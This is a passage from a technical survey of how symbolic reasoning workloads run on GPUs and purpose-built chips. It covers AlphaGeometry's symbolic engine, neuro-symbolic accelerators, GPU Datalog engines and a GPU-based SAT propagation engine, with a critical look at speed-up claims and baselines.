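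This kernel evidently had a lot of independent work, because it used 70.3% of the memory bandwidth, whereas a program with only a few chains of reads would leave the memory nearly idle. Even with perfect scheduling, it could run only about 1.4 times faster on the same chip unless it moved fewer bytes. A different data layout or a better algorithm might reduce the number of bytes moved, but the profile can't show by how much.

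In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part took 63.8% of the running time but did only 19.3% of the floating-point operations, so it did them at about one-seventh of the neural part's rate. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hardware was poorly used. It's weaker evidence than the kernel measurements, though, because comparing two symbols isn't a floating-point operation, and even a perfectly efficient logic program could do almost no floating-point operations.

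### How much faster better code made AlphaGeometry

A program that runs slowly on an expensive chip may just be badly written. AlphaGeometry is a good case for checking this, because its developers later rewrote the symbolic part.

AlphaGeometry alternates between a language model, which suggests extra points to add to a diagram, and an engine called DDAR, which works out what follows. DDAR applies a fixed set of geometry rules forwards, from known facts to new ones. It also derives new linear equations between angles and between lengths by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from another. According to *Newclid* (2024), which presents a replacement for DDAR, the original engine was written in Python. Python usually runs this kind of code far more slowly than a language such as C++.

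*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes to the engine. The first was a better algorithm. The old engine tried its rules on all combinations of points, and in the worst case its search for similar triangles took on the order of N⁸ steps for N points. The new engine goes through every set of three points once, computes a key for the triangle's shape, and checks whether that key has already appeared. With 50 points there are 19,600 triangles, while 50⁸ is about 39 trillion. The second change was to rewrite the Gaussian elimination in C++.

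The team timed both engines on a machine with a 64-core CPU. The old engine took 1,179.57 seconds on average and the new one 3.45 seconds, a speed-up of about 342 times without a GPU. The speed-up comes from both the algorithm and the C++ code. It is far larger than the six- or sevenfold gap between the logic kernel and matrix multiplication in the A6000 measurements.

*Aristotle* (2025), which presents a theorem-proving system of the same name, reports a similar gain. Its geometry engine, Yuclid, is also written in C++ and runs up to 500 times faster than the first AlphaGeometry's. Before proving anything, Yuclid checks the diagram's coordinates to find which rules could apply, so it skips statements that are false in the drawing. It also stores its partial progress on each statement, so it doesn't repeat the work when the statement appears in another rule. The whole program finishes in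 less time than Python code takes to build the diagram.

Wan and colleagues profiled the original AlphaGeometry. If its symbolic part ran 342 times faster, that part's share of the running time would drop from 63.8% to about 0.5%, and the neural network would become the bottleneck. This is a rough estimate, since the two teams used different problems and machines. Still, it means the 63.8% is weak evidence about whether geometric deduction needs different hardware.

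Chervonyi and colleagues timed the old and new engines on 25 olympiad problems that DDAR can't solve without extra points. Both engines failed on all 25, but the new one took 3.45 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. The speed helps when the language model proposes extra points, because the system can test hundreds of proposals in the time one used to take. The complete AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for its predecessor. But it also had a stronger language model, a new search method, and a formal language that could express 88% of the problems instead of 66%, so these totals don't show how much the faster engine contributed.

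### How much of the "symbolic" work is logic

Part of AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine does linear algebra. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes how such engines can put their equations into a matrix of coefficients, with one row per equation and one column per variable. GPUs are better suited to this kind of work than to matching rules. In other systems, nearly everything that researchers label symbolic is arithmetic.

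*Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier profiling study, reported even more extreme figures than the A6000 measurements. In NVSA, a system that solves visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, the symbolic part took 92.1% of the running time on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. Two of its main kernels used 90.9% and 78.4% of the memory bandwidth but reached only 3.0% and 2.3% of peak compute throughput. These figures alone do not show that GPUs are unsuited to logic.

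The two kernels, however, perform elementwise arithmetic on long lists of numbers. NVSA represents each symbol, such as "red" or "triangle", as a vector, and combines two vectors by circular convolution. For vectors A and B with N entries, entry n of the result is

C[n] = A[0] × B[n] + A[1] × B[n − 1] + … + A[N − 1] × B[n − N + 1]

where a negative position wraps around to the end of B. For N = 3, the first entry is A[0]B[0] + A[1]B[2] + A[2]B[1]. The operation contains no rules to match and no choices to undo. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CogSys*, found that circular convolution and vector multiplication took 80% of the symbolic running time in a group of such systems.

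The 2024 study reviewed 17 systems and classified three as not using vectors. Two of these apply logic rules, and the third applies operations to predefined objects. None of the three was among the seven systems the study then profiled. Three of those seven handle logical formulas, but they do so by turning logic into arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1.

Vector arithmetic and logic can both be memory-bound, but the remedies are different. In their CogSys paper, Wan and colleagues explain that a GPU computes the circular convolution of two vectors, A and B, by multiplying A by a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of B. For vectors of 1,024 entries, this takes about two operations for each number moved. A chip that reads B once and shifts it internally does about 682 operations for each number moved, so its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. This works because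 the destination of every number is known in advance. CogSys plans its entire schedule before the program runs, which a rule search can't do.

The systems also differ in how well they tolerate rounding. *CogSys* reports that reducing NVSA's numbers from 32 bits to 8 lowered its test accuracy only from 98.9% to 98.7%. *NSFlow* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used 8-bit numbers for NVSA's neural network and 4-bit numbers for its symbolic part. By this measure, NVSA's symbolic part tolerates rounding better than its neural network does, which could hardly be true of a program that compares exact names.

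The A6000 study is more relevant to symbolic AI because it has a separate column for logic. However, two of its six kernels compute probabilities, and a third multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. According to the study's table, one of the six systems, the text-filling program Ctrl-G, has probabilistic models but no logic outside its neural network. The table also lists a SAT solver as part of AlphaGeometry, which doesn't match how Chervonyi and colleagues or *Newclid* describe DDAR. The direct evidence on how logic runs on a GPU therefore comes from a single kernel, and it's unclear how closely that kernel resembles AlphaGeometry's own code.

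### Chips designed for mixed workloads

If most of a GPU's arithmetic units are wasted when it runs logic, a chip with fewer arithmetic units and better data movement might do the same work far more efficiently. REASON is such a design. It handles the logical and probabilistic parts of a program while a GPU beside it runs the neural network. Its 80 small processing nodes form trees, so a message can reach all N nodes at the bottom of a tree in about log N steps.

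Wan and colleagues trace how REASON would work through part of a Boolean problem. The controller sets one variable to false and sends this choice down the tree. In the same clock cycle, separate nodes derive that a second variable must be true and a third must be false. These results travel back up to the controller, which queues them and sends them out one at a time, because handling a later contradiction requires a record of which assignment forced which. If a contradiction occurs, the controller empties the queue and stops any memory reads that are no longer needed.

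According to its designers, REASON runs the test systems about 12 times faster than the A6000 and about 50 times faster than the Orin NX, a small GPU for robots and other devices. They had not built the chip when they reported this. They completed a physical layout for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, estimated the chip's speed with a simulator, and compared the results with measurements on real GPUs. The team's later slides show a separate 40-nanometre chip for neuro-symbolic models that reached tape-out, when designers send a chip for manufacturing, but Wan and colleagues still describe REASON's results as a simulation.

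The 50-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. The neural part took 36.2% of AlphaGeometry's running time on the A6000, and the paper describes similar trends on the Orin NX. If REASON cut the symbolic part's time to zero and the neural part ran no faster, the whole system would be only about 2.8 times faster. Yet the paper reports that REASON cuts the time for olympiad geometry to 2.07% of the Orin NX's, which would require the neural part to run at least 17 times faster as well. The software improvements listed for that part make it 2.8 to 5 times faster. The large speed-ups may describe the symbolic part alone, although the paper presents them as results for complete systems.

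Against the A100, a data-centre GPU of the same generation as the A6000, REASON's speed advantage shrinks to 1.6 times, but its designers estimate that it is 268 times as energy-efficient. REASON would draw about 2 watts and take up 6 square millimetres, while the A6000 draws 300 watts and takes up 628 square millimetres. The design therefore looks more useful for reasoning in a robot or a phone than for proving harder theorems in a data centre.

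CogSys follows a similar plan for vector-based systems, with circuits that switch between matrix multiplication and circular convolution. Its designers also laid it out for a 28-nanometre process and simulated it. They report that it is 4 to 96 times as fast as desktop and small embedded GPUs, but only 1.43 times as fast as the A100. NSFlow generates designs for field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Yang and colleagues report that it runs 31 times faster than the Jetson TX2, another small embedded GPU, and more than twice as fast as a larger GPU. Both projects mainly speed up vector arithmetic, so we can't extrapolate their results to unification or rule search.

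Mixed neural and symbolic systems ran about three times faster on NVIDIA's 2020 data-centre GPU, the A100, than on its 2017 predecessor, the V100. This ratio follows from the comparisons with REASON, which is 4.91 times faster than the V100 but only 1.60 times faster than the A100. The CogSys figures, 4.43 and 1.43, give almost the same ratio. Ordinary GPU development therefore sped these systems up without any chip designed for reasoning, although the measurements include their neural networks and don't show how much faster the logic ran.

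## Rule evaluation on GPUs: the Datalog experiments

Datalog, a rule language without nested terms, is the form of symbolic reasoning that researchers have moved to GPUs most successfully. Programmers use it mainly to analyse programs, for instance to work out which variables may refer to the same object in memory. In *Optimizing Datalog for the GPU*, Sun, Shovon and colleagues (2023) ran one such analysis on the web server httpd and derived more than 300 million facts from about 1.5 million, a volume of matching that can keep a GPU busy.

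### From a rule to a join

The water-supply rules are a Datalog program. Before running it, an engine replaces each name with an integer and stores "feeds" as a table with two columns. Then it applies the rule

```
supplies(X, Z)  if  feeds(X, Y) and supplies(Y, Z)
```

by finding every pair of rows, one from each table, in which the second column of "feeds" equals the first column of "supplies". Database engineers call this a join. Each matching pair yields a new row with the two remaining values, X and Z.

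Repeating the full join in every round would derive all the old facts again. Modern engines use semi-naïve evaluation, which joins only the facts that were new in the previous round:

new facts in round i + 1 = (feeds ⋈ new facts in round i) − all facts so far

Here ⋈ is the join, and the minus sign removes facts the engine already has. Suppose the town adds a fifth pipe, a bypass straight from the spring to the pump.

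| Round | Facts joined with "feeds" | Facts derived | Facts kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None, since the first rule just copies the pipes | 5, one for each pipe | All 5 |
| 2 | The 5 from round 1 | Spring–fountain, spring–pump, tank–school, spring–school | All except spring–pump |
| 3 | The 3 from round 2 | Spring–school | None |

In round 2 the engine finds that water also flows from the spring to the pump through the tank, but it already has that fact because of the bypass. In round 3 it finds only a second route to the school, which adds no new fact, so it stops. The full join would have produced five old conclusions in round 3 instead of one.

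Removing duplicate facts can take longer than finding matches. Soufflé, for years the standard CPU engine, keeps its facts in shared data structures, and its threads sometimes wait for one another to insert into them. Sun and colleagues found that with 32 threads, Soufflé spent 77.8% of its time on a reachability test inserting facts and removing duplicates serially. Even if the rest of the work took no time, Soufflé would run the test only about 1.3 times faster.

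### Fewer rounds, more work

In Datalog, a programmer can get the effect of splitting paths in the middle by changing one rule, so that it joins paths to paths:

```
supplies(X, Z)  if  supplies(X, Y) and supplies(Y, Z)
```

The longest known path now doubles in every round, so a chain of 1,024 pipes takes about 10 rounds instead of about 1,024.

This again takes extra work, because the engine derives each path once for every point between its ends. It makes about 179 million derivations, 342 times as many as with the usual rule. About 45 million of them happen in a last round that only confirms that no paths are missing.

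On a GPU, the wasteful rule might still be faster on this chain. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an A100 sorted 500 million pairs of integers in about 0.16 seconds, so it could sort 179 million in about 0.06. The best current GPU engine takes roughly a millisecond per round when there is little to do, so a thousand rounds would take about a second. The comparison leaves out the time for the joins.

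The second rule would probably do worse than the usual one on a large network. The usual rule takes 606 rounds on a map of US roads and derives 871 million facts. If the second rule found each fact even a hundred times, the engine would have to sort about 700 gigabytes of rows. A programmer can sometimes reduce the number of sequential steps by doing more work in parallel, but the extra work grows quickly with the number of routes. Because Datalog is P-complete, nobody expects an efficient way to do this for every program.

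### Fitting the join to a GPU

Soufflé turns each rule into nested loops and runs the outermost one in parallel, as *Making Formulog Fast* (2024) explains. The inner loops look up matching rows in tree-like structures. These suit GPUs poorly because a thread must follow one link after another and may have to request memory while running. Biberstein, Li and colleagues (2025) rule them out for these reasons in *Lobster* and recommend sorted arrays.

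Sun and colleagues presented the engine GPUlog (GDlog in later papers) in 2023. It stores each table as a plain array, along with a list of row numbers in sorted order and a hash table that maps each value to the place where its rows begin in that list. To find everything the tank supplies, a thread looks up "tank" in the hash table, jumps to the first matching row and reads on until the value changes. *Column-Oriented Datalog on the GPU* (Sun, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, VFLog, which stores each column separately so that the 32 threads of a warp read 32 neighbouring numbers.

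Each thread then needs a place to write its results, but the number of results isn't known in advance, since one row may have no matches and the next a million. If all threads drew places from one shared counter, they would have to queue for it, so VFLog counts the matches first and writes the results afterwards. If four rows have 3, 1, 0 and 2 matches, adding up the counts in order gives the starting positions 0, 3, 4 and 4 and a total of 6. The engine reserves six places, and each thread writes only to its own. SRDatalog, the newest engine in this line, does the matching twice, once to count and once to write. Sun, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Worst-Case Optimal Datalog to GPUs*, judged that repeating the matching would take less time than queuing.

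Uneven data can slow a GPU even when memory is well organised. In a Java program, a few types such as Object turn up almost everywhere. If each group of threads handles one value, the group that gets Object keeps working long after the others finish. In one rule that Sun and colleagues tested, a single value accounted for 75.5% of the work, so with one value per group, the whole chip could run that rule at most 1.3 times faster than a single group.

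SRDatalog counts the work for each value before the join starts, lays it end to end and cuts it into equal slices. Four values with 4, 9, 1 and 4 units of work make 18 units in total, so four groups get at most 5 each, and the value with 9 units is split between three groups. On six rules from a Java analysis, the join ran 1.1 to 35.8 times faster with this balancing than without it. However, the slices account only for the first variable in the join. The rule that gained least had uneven work in later variables, and the rule that gained most did so because the engine had rewritten it to put the common types first.

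### Joins that overflow memory

Many rules in program analysis have six to eight conditions. An engine that joins two tables at a time has to store what it has found before it goes on to the next condition, and this intermediate table can be far larger than the final answer. A rule that looks for triangles in a network already shows the problem:

```
triangle(X, Y, Z)  if  link(X, Y) and link(Y, Z) and link(Z, X)
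```

Joining the first two conditions lists every path of two links. *Distributed Datalog at Scale with Worst-Case Optimal Joins* (Qi, Gilray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four links into a hub and four out of it. That makes 16 paths, only one of which meets the third condition. With half a million links on each side, there would be 250 billion paths, which at 12 bytes each would fill three terabytes. Yet a million links can form at most around a billion triangles.

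A worst-case optimal join avoids making this list by picking values for one variable at a time and checking each value against all the conditions that mention that variable. For X, it keeps only points with both incoming and outgoing links. For each remaining X, it keeps each Y that X links to and that has outgoing links, then looks for a Z that Y links to and that links back to X. If the points on the far side of the hub have no outgoing links, the search ends at Y without storing any paths. The join is called worst-case optimal because, apart from small factors, its running time never exceeds the size of the largest answer that input tables of the same size could produce.

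The best-known method of this kind is Leapfrog Triejoin, which moves through several sorted lists in step and skips ahead to the next value they might share. In their VFLog paper, Sun and colleagues called it unsuitable for GPUs because the skipping is inherently sequential. A year later, a team that included all four of them had a version running in SRDatalog. Each search is still sequential, but the threads in a group cooperate on it, and the GPU runs thousands of searches at once. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims that a symbolic method can't run on a GPU.

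SRDatalog still stores an intermediate table when it helps. One Java rule has six conditions, and evaluating them in a single join would need six nested loops, whose variables would take up too much of the chip's fastest memory. The engine moves two conditions into a helper rule, whose results it stores, and evaluates the other four together.

### From slow prototypes to large speed-ups

The first GPU versions of Datalog, from 2013 onwards, failed to beat Soufflé, according to Qi and colleagues. On an H100, GPUlog was 6 to 20 times faster than Soufflé at finding everything reachable in six large graphs, and about 35 to 45 times faster at analysing three C programs. Sun and colleagues call it the first GPU engine to beat CPU engines. But in their own results an earlier prototype, GPUJoin, also beat Soufflé on the four reachability graphs it could fit in memory, although it handled only two-column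 tables and couldn't run the other tests.

The larger figures are partly due to a weak baseline. Soufflé had 32 cores for the program analyses but kept only 4.5 to 7 of them busy on average. The H100 also costs much more than the 32-core processor. It can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, compared with about 190 billion for the CPU, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gain to this difference.

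VFLog computed reachability 2.5 times faster on average than GPUlog on the same GPU, and 25 to 81 times faster than Soufflé. The paper says that Soufflé ran on a newer processor with 64 cores, but four of the six Soufflé times match those GPUlog's developers had measured on 32 cores, so the baseline may come from those earlier tests.

Running the same design on a CPU and a GPU is a better test of the hardware. The VFLog team also did this, writing a CPU version of VFLog with similar data structures and comparing the two on a standard benchmark for reasoning over knowledge graphs.

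| Size of the benchmark | Nemo, an existing CPU engine | VFLog on a 64-core CPU | VFLog on an H100 | Speed-up of the H100 over the same design on the CPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.65 s | 0.15 s | 0.01 s | 15 |
| Medium | 6.34 s | 0.71 s | 0.03 s | 24 |
| Large | 62.32 s | 6.47 s | 0.16 s | 40 |

On the large version, VFLog on the H100 was about 390 times faster than Nemo. Better data structures account for a factor of nearly 10 and the move to the GPU for about 40. Sun and colleagues attribute the GPU's factor of 40 mainly to memory bandwidth, but the H100 has less than eight times the bandwidth of the CPU they used, so bandwidth alone can't explain the gain. A GPU also hides the delay of scattered reads better, and the CPU version may have been less well tuned.

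Rule engines have also gained from newer GPUs without any redesign. GPUlog ran the same tests 1.7 to 2.1 times faster on the H100 than on the A100, the previous generation. This comparison is small and covers only Datalog and one change of generation, but it is some of the most direct evidence there is on whether symbolic programs can benefit from better GPUs as neural networks did.

Lobster applies the same techniques to programs that combine rules with a neural network. In one test, a network estimates from an image which neighbouring squares a dashed line connects, and two Datalog rules then determine whether the line joins two dots. Every fact carries a probability, and the engine passes error signals back through the rules to train the network. Biberstein and colleagues report that Lobster ran eight applications 5.3 times as fast on average as Scallop, a CPU engine for the same kind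 of program. When they trained complete systems, the speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 16 times, because the neural part already ran on a GPU and got no faster. Training on the dashed-line task took 32 hours instead of 41.

However, Scallop is slow at plain logic. On reachability it was 30 to 90 times slower than Soufflé. Lobster was faster than Soufflé there too. To run efficiently, Lobster keeps only the most probable proof of each fact and sets a maximum proof length in advance, whereas Scallop can keep several alternative proofs. On the shortest of the RNA sequences, Lobster was 40% slower than Scallop, but on many longer ones it was about a hundred times faster.

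### A stronger CPU baseline

Most of these comparisons use Soufflé, and CPU engines have improved since. Qi and colleagues built a CPU engine that uses worst-case optimal joins. On one 32-core machine, it found everything reachable in the US road network in 20.2 seconds, while Soufflé took 190. VFLog took 9.55 seconds on an H100 for what appears to be the same network. If so, the GPU is about 2 times faster on this problem instead of 25, though the machines differed and the CPU time includes reading the data.

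The new CPU engine also beat an engine that spreads Datalog over many GPUs. It was 3.7 times faster on the road network with 32 processes each, and 1.5 times faster with 512. Adding processes helped the CPU engine less and less, because it spent more and more of its time sending new facts between machines. Going from 32 to 2,048 processes, 64 times as many, made it at most 14.3 times faster on any test. Its time on the road network rose from 2.5 seconds with 512 processes to 7.3 seconds with 2,048.

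These results show that the size of a GPU speed-up depends heavily on the engine chosen for comparison, so a fair test needs several strong baselines and hardware of similar cost. The speed-ups are still real, and other workloads may suit GPUs better than reachability in a road network, which has a single simple rule and takes hundreds of rounds.

### SRDatalog against three CPU engines

The SRDatalog experiments come closest to such a test. Sun and colleagues ran their engine on one RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They compared it with three CPU engines running on 32 cores of a recent AMD server processor with 256 gigabytes of memory. Each machine cost about $1 an hour to rent. Besides Soufflé, they tested Ascent, which compiles rules into Rust code, and FlowLog, which handles small updates especially efficiently.

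SRDatalog was faster than all three CPU engines on each of the 17 datasets. The paper's main text reports geometric mean speed-ups of 21 times over Ascent, 14 over FlowLog and 26 over Soufflé. The abstract gives a range of 21 to 47, which matches the arithmetic means for Ascent and Soufflé. A few very large ratios raise those means. Recalculating the geometric means from the published results gives about 18, 13 and 26. Measured against the fastest CPU engine on each dataset, the mean speed-up is about 10. That figure is the most useful for someone deciding which machine to rent, and it is still a large gain for the same money.

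The speed-ups vary widely with the type of program.

| Workload | Datasets | Rounds | SRDatalog's time per round, in milliseconds | Speed-up over the three CPU engines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| andersen, which traces what pointers refer to | 2 | 24–25 | 2.4–5 | 32–214 |
| CSPA, a more detailed analysis of C programs | 2 | 31–34 | 24–28 | 15–48 |
| galen, a medical knowledge base | 1 | 33 | 8.5 | 23–74 |
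| doop, an analysis of Java programs | 4 | 167–253 | 5–9 | 5.2–35 |
| ddisasm, which recovers source-like code from compiled programs | 4 | 530–1,542 | 0.9–1.3 | 2.7–23 |
| polonius, which checks memory use in Rust programs | 4 | 1,360–2,322 | 0.6–1.8 | 9.5–51 |

The andersen runs finish in about 25 rounds, each with a huge join that keeps the whole GPU busy. The ddisasm runs need hundreds or thousands of rounds, most of which add only a few facts. A GPU takes some time to start each step and reserve memory for it, even when the step involves little work, and most of its processors are idle meanwhile. The smallest gain, 2.7 times over FlowLog, came from a ddisasm dataset with 1,192 rounds. FlowLog took only 2.4 milliseconds per round on that dataset, so there was little time to save.

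The number of rounds alone doesn't explain the results, though, because polonius has even more rounds than ddisasm and still speeds up by about 10 to 51 times. On one polonius dataset, Ascent took 48 milliseconds per round and SRDatalog took less than 2. The rounds must run in sequence on any machine, so the speedup depends on how much work each round contains.

SRDatalog reduces the overhead of small rounds in two ways. It collects new facts in a small buffer and merges them into the main table only when the buffer is full, instead of rewriting a huge table for a handful of rows. It also runs independent rules at the same time. This is safe because a Datalog program of this kind only adds facts, so the order in which its rules run doesn't affect the final result. On the Java analyses, the engine was 1.27 to 1.66 times faster when it ran rules together than when it ran them one by one. On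 programs where one or two rules account for nearly all the computation, running rules together made almost no difference.

These figures have some limits. Sun and colleagues tested only the recursive core of each analysis and left out features such as arithmetic. The benchmark contains only a small part of the full ddisasm, which has more than 3,000 rules. They also excluded data-loading time, which matters most where the reasoning is quickest. SRDatalog finished the larger andersen dataset in 0.12 seconds, while FlowLog took 5.1 seconds. If each also spent one second loading the dataset's 68 million facts, the speed-up would fall from 43 times to about 5.

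Sun and colleagues left earlier GPU engines such as VFLog out of this comparison because their intermediate tables overflow the GPU's memory on rules with many conditions. However, GPUlog had already run some of the six workloads, the CSPA analyses of httpd and PostgreSQL, on an H100. Where the tables do overflow, SRDatalog made the analyses possible on a GPU, but it did so through a better join algorithm, and CPU engines could already run them. A Datalog engine derives every fact that follows from its input, so a faster one gives the same answer sooner. It can do more only by taking on larger inputs, and GPU memory limits their size. GPUlog needed up to 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes to hold the 1.9 billion facts in its results for a network of scientific co-authors.

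### What changes when terms can be nested

A stored Datalog fact contains only integers, so a variable in a rule takes the value in its column, and a variable that appears twice requires two integers to be equal. Evaluating rules therefore doesn't require following pointers to compare nested terms, which profiling suggests would be slow on a GPU.

Adding nested terms back to Datalog can make forward evaluation run forever. For example, a rule might say that s(X) is a number if X is a number, where s(X) stands for the number after X. An engine that works forwards from zero would never stop deriving new facts. Dovier, Formisano and colleagues (2021) note in *Parallel Logic Programming* that forward evaluation suits programs with finitely many conclusions, while working backwards from a goal can still find particular conclusions when there are infinitely many. GPU engines tend to handle only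 the finite case, and XLOG, by Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), rejects programs with unbounded terms before running them.

If a program limits the depth of its terms and its facts contain no variables, most of the GPU techniques could probably still work. An engine could give each distinct term its own number, so that two terms are equal exactly when their numbers are equal. Joins would then compare integers as before, and the main extra work would be building new terms and looking up their numbers.

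Every fast join described so far finds matching rows by looking for equal values in some column, which is not enough when stored formulas contain variables. For example, p(X, a) and p(b, Y) unify, with X = b and Y = a, although they have no argument in common. An engine that looks up b in a hash table or a sorted list won't find X. General theorem provers store formulas with variables all the time, so they need other ways to find candidates, and the speed-ups for Datalog don't simply carry over to them.

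The other difference is that a Datalog engine doesn't have to choose which rule to apply. It applies every rule to every fact, and since it needs all the conclusions anyway, deriving thousands at once wastes little work. Production systems such as OPS5, an older type of rule engine, choose one rule to apply at a time and may then delete facts that other rules depended on. A theorem prover can draw an unlimited number of conclusions but needs only the few that lead to its proof. A GPU could help it draw conclusions faster, but if most of them are irrelevant, the prover may get no closer to the proof.

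## Boolean search on GPUs and large clusters

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Like Datalog, it has no nested terms, but a SAT solver has to guess, and many of its guesses are wrong, so SAT is a good test of whether parallel hardware helps with search. SAT also covers a lot of ordinary deduction, because a program can test whether a conclusion follows from a set of Boolean rules by checking whether the rules can all be true while the conclusion is false.

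### How a SAT solver searches

Solvers read a formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. This formula has five variables and six clauses:

```
1.  not a or not b or c
2.  not a or not b or d
3.  not c or not d
4.  b or e
5.  b or not e
6.  a or not b
```

The standard search method is conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver first guesses, say, that a is true. Nothing follows yet, so it also guesses that b is true. Now only c can make clause 1 true, so c must be true, and clause 2 forces d to be true in the same way. Propagation means setting forced variables like this until nothing more follows or a clause fails. Here clause 3 fails because c and d are both true.

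The solver traces the failure to a and b together and adds clause 7, "not a or not b". It takes back its guess about b but keeps a. Clause 7 then forces b to be false, clause 4 forces e to be true, and clause 5 fails. This second failure depends only on b, so the solver adds clause 8, which is just "b", and takes back its guess about a. With b true, clause 6 requires a to be true and clause 7 requires it to be false. The solver has no guesses left to take back, so the formula can't be true.

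The solver reached the second failure because of clause 7, and it needed both new clauses to finish. In a long search, too, each new clause changes what follows from the next guess, so a second processor can't start on the thousandth failure while the first is still working on the tenth. But it can start in a different part of the search. Clause 8 follows from clauses 4 and 5 alone, and a processor that began by guessing that b is false would have found it at once.

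### Why the best propagation method suits a CPU

According to Nadel and colleagues, a CDCL solver spends most of its time on propagation, so that is the obvious part to move to a GPU. Propagation can be hard to parallelize because it is P-complete and can involve long chains of forced steps. In practice, a bigger obstacle is that CPU solvers have become very good at avoiding unnecessary work.

Each time a variable gets a value, a simple propagator looks at every clause that contains that variable. Modern solvers pick two literals in each clause that are not false and watch only those. As long as neither watched literal is false, the clause can't force anything, so the solver ignores it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another literal in the clause to watch. In a clause with a hundred literals, 98 can become false before the solver has to read the clause. When the solver takes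 back a guess, it can leave the watches where they are.

Watched literals save a CPU a lot of time, but they are awkward on a GPU. One thread may find a replacement literal immediately while another has to search its clause to the end, so the threads of a warp diverge. Moving a watch also means taking the clause off one literal's list and putting it on another's, and thousands of threads would have to update the same lists at once.

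Two earlier groups spread a single propagation across a GPU by giving different clauses to different threads. They reported speed-ups of up to 15 and 6.7 times, but only over their own CPU programs, which scanned the clauses instead of watching literals. Another group ran the whole search on a GPU, using random formulas, and acknowledged that sequential solvers were orders of magnitude faster. None of the SAT work that Nadel and colleagues survey reports GPU propagation faster than watched literals on a CPU.

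### A hundred thousand assignments at once

In October 2026 Nadel and colleagues presented GPAP, an engine that runs many propagations in parallel on the same formula rather than trying to speed up a single one. Each propagation runs in its own warp and starts from a different assignment of values.

For each clause, GPAP stores the number of literals that aren't yet false and the sum of their indices, instead of using watches. The literal x₁ has index 0, "not x₁" has index 1, x₂ has index 2, and so on. In the clause "x₂ or not x₅ or x₇", the indices are 2, 9 and 12.

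| Event | Literals not yet false | Count | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | x₂, not x₅, x₇ | 3 | 23 |
| x₅ becomes true | x₂, x₇ | 2 | 14 |
| x₂ becomes false | x₇ | 1 | 12 |

Once the count reaches 1, the sum is the index of the only literal left. Here the sum is 12, so x₇ must be true, and the engine can determine this without reading the clause. A count of 0 means the clause has failed. Each update is a subtraction regardless of the clause, so the threads of a warp can do 32 of them in lockstep.

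The engine packs the count and the sum into one 32-bit word and updates both with a single subtraction. GPU hardware can do this without locks, as one indivisible operation that also returns the old value. If two threads update the same clause at once, the hardware performs one update before the other, and each thread can compute from the old value it receives whether its own update left one literal or none.

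GPAP has to update every clause that contains a newly false literal, including clauses that a solver using watched literals would skip. A solver that backtracks would also have to restore all the counts and sums. GPAP avoids this because it discards any assignment that leads to a failed clause instead of backtracking.

Each job needs its own counts and sums, so memory limits how many jobs fit. For a formula with N variables and M clauses of three or more literals,

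bytes per job = 4M + 4N + N/4

The first term is one word per clause, the second is a queue of variables still to be processed, and the third is the assignment, at two bits per variable. With 32,000 clauses and 10,000 variables, a job takes about 170,000 bytes, so a GPU with 24 gigabytes has room for about 140,000 jobs. The largest formula in the tests had 1.1 million clauses and left room for 5,161 jobs. The GPU runs only a few thousand warps at a time and starts the other jobs as those finish.

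### What the GPU gains, and over what

Nadel and colleagues used the engine to build GPAP-S, a sampler for testing chip designs. Engineers simulate a chip on many random inputs before manufacturing, and they often want inputs that produce a particular output. One formula can describe both the circuit and the desired output, so every solution is a usable test. GPAP-S sets up to eight input variables at random, propagates, and keeps setting more until the assignment is complete or a clause fails.

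The baseline was CMSGen, a CDCL solver with randomised guesses, running on one core of an Intel Xeon. GPAP-S ran on an NVIDIA L4, a small data-centre GPU. In steady state, GPAP-S produced samples 83 to 1,571 times faster than CMSGen on average, depending on the circuits and targets. With the time to read and prepare the formula included, it was 31 to 494 times faster.

But a server CPU has many cores, and sampling is easy to divide between them because each core can run its own copy of CMSGen. The table estimates the result for 64 cores by dividing the measured speed-ups by 64. This somewhat overstates the CPU's performance, since 64 copies would compete for memory.

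| Circuits and target output | Speed-up over one core, steady state | Speed-up over one core, end to end | Estimate for 64 cores, steady state | Estimate for 64 cores, end to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without memory, common output | 1,335 | 464 | 21 | 7.3 |
| Without memory, rare output | 240 | 62 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| 25 clock cycles, common output | 866 | 344 | 14 | 5.4 |
| 25 clock cycles, rare output | 83 | 31 | 1.3 | 0.48 |
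| 50 clock cycles, common output | 1,571 | 494 | 25 | 7.7 |
| 50 clock cycles, rare output | 86 | 37 | 1.3 | 0.57 |

The GPU would still be well ahead of a whole CPU on common outputs. On rare ones, it would be slightly ahead in steady state, but on the longer circuits it would take about twice as long as the CPU end to end. The end-to-end figures are for 50,000 samples. Preparation time doesn't depend on the number of samples, so generating more would favour the GPU. The averages also leave out 28 cases in which only GPAP-S produced any samples within its one-minute limit, though 64 cores might have produced some too.

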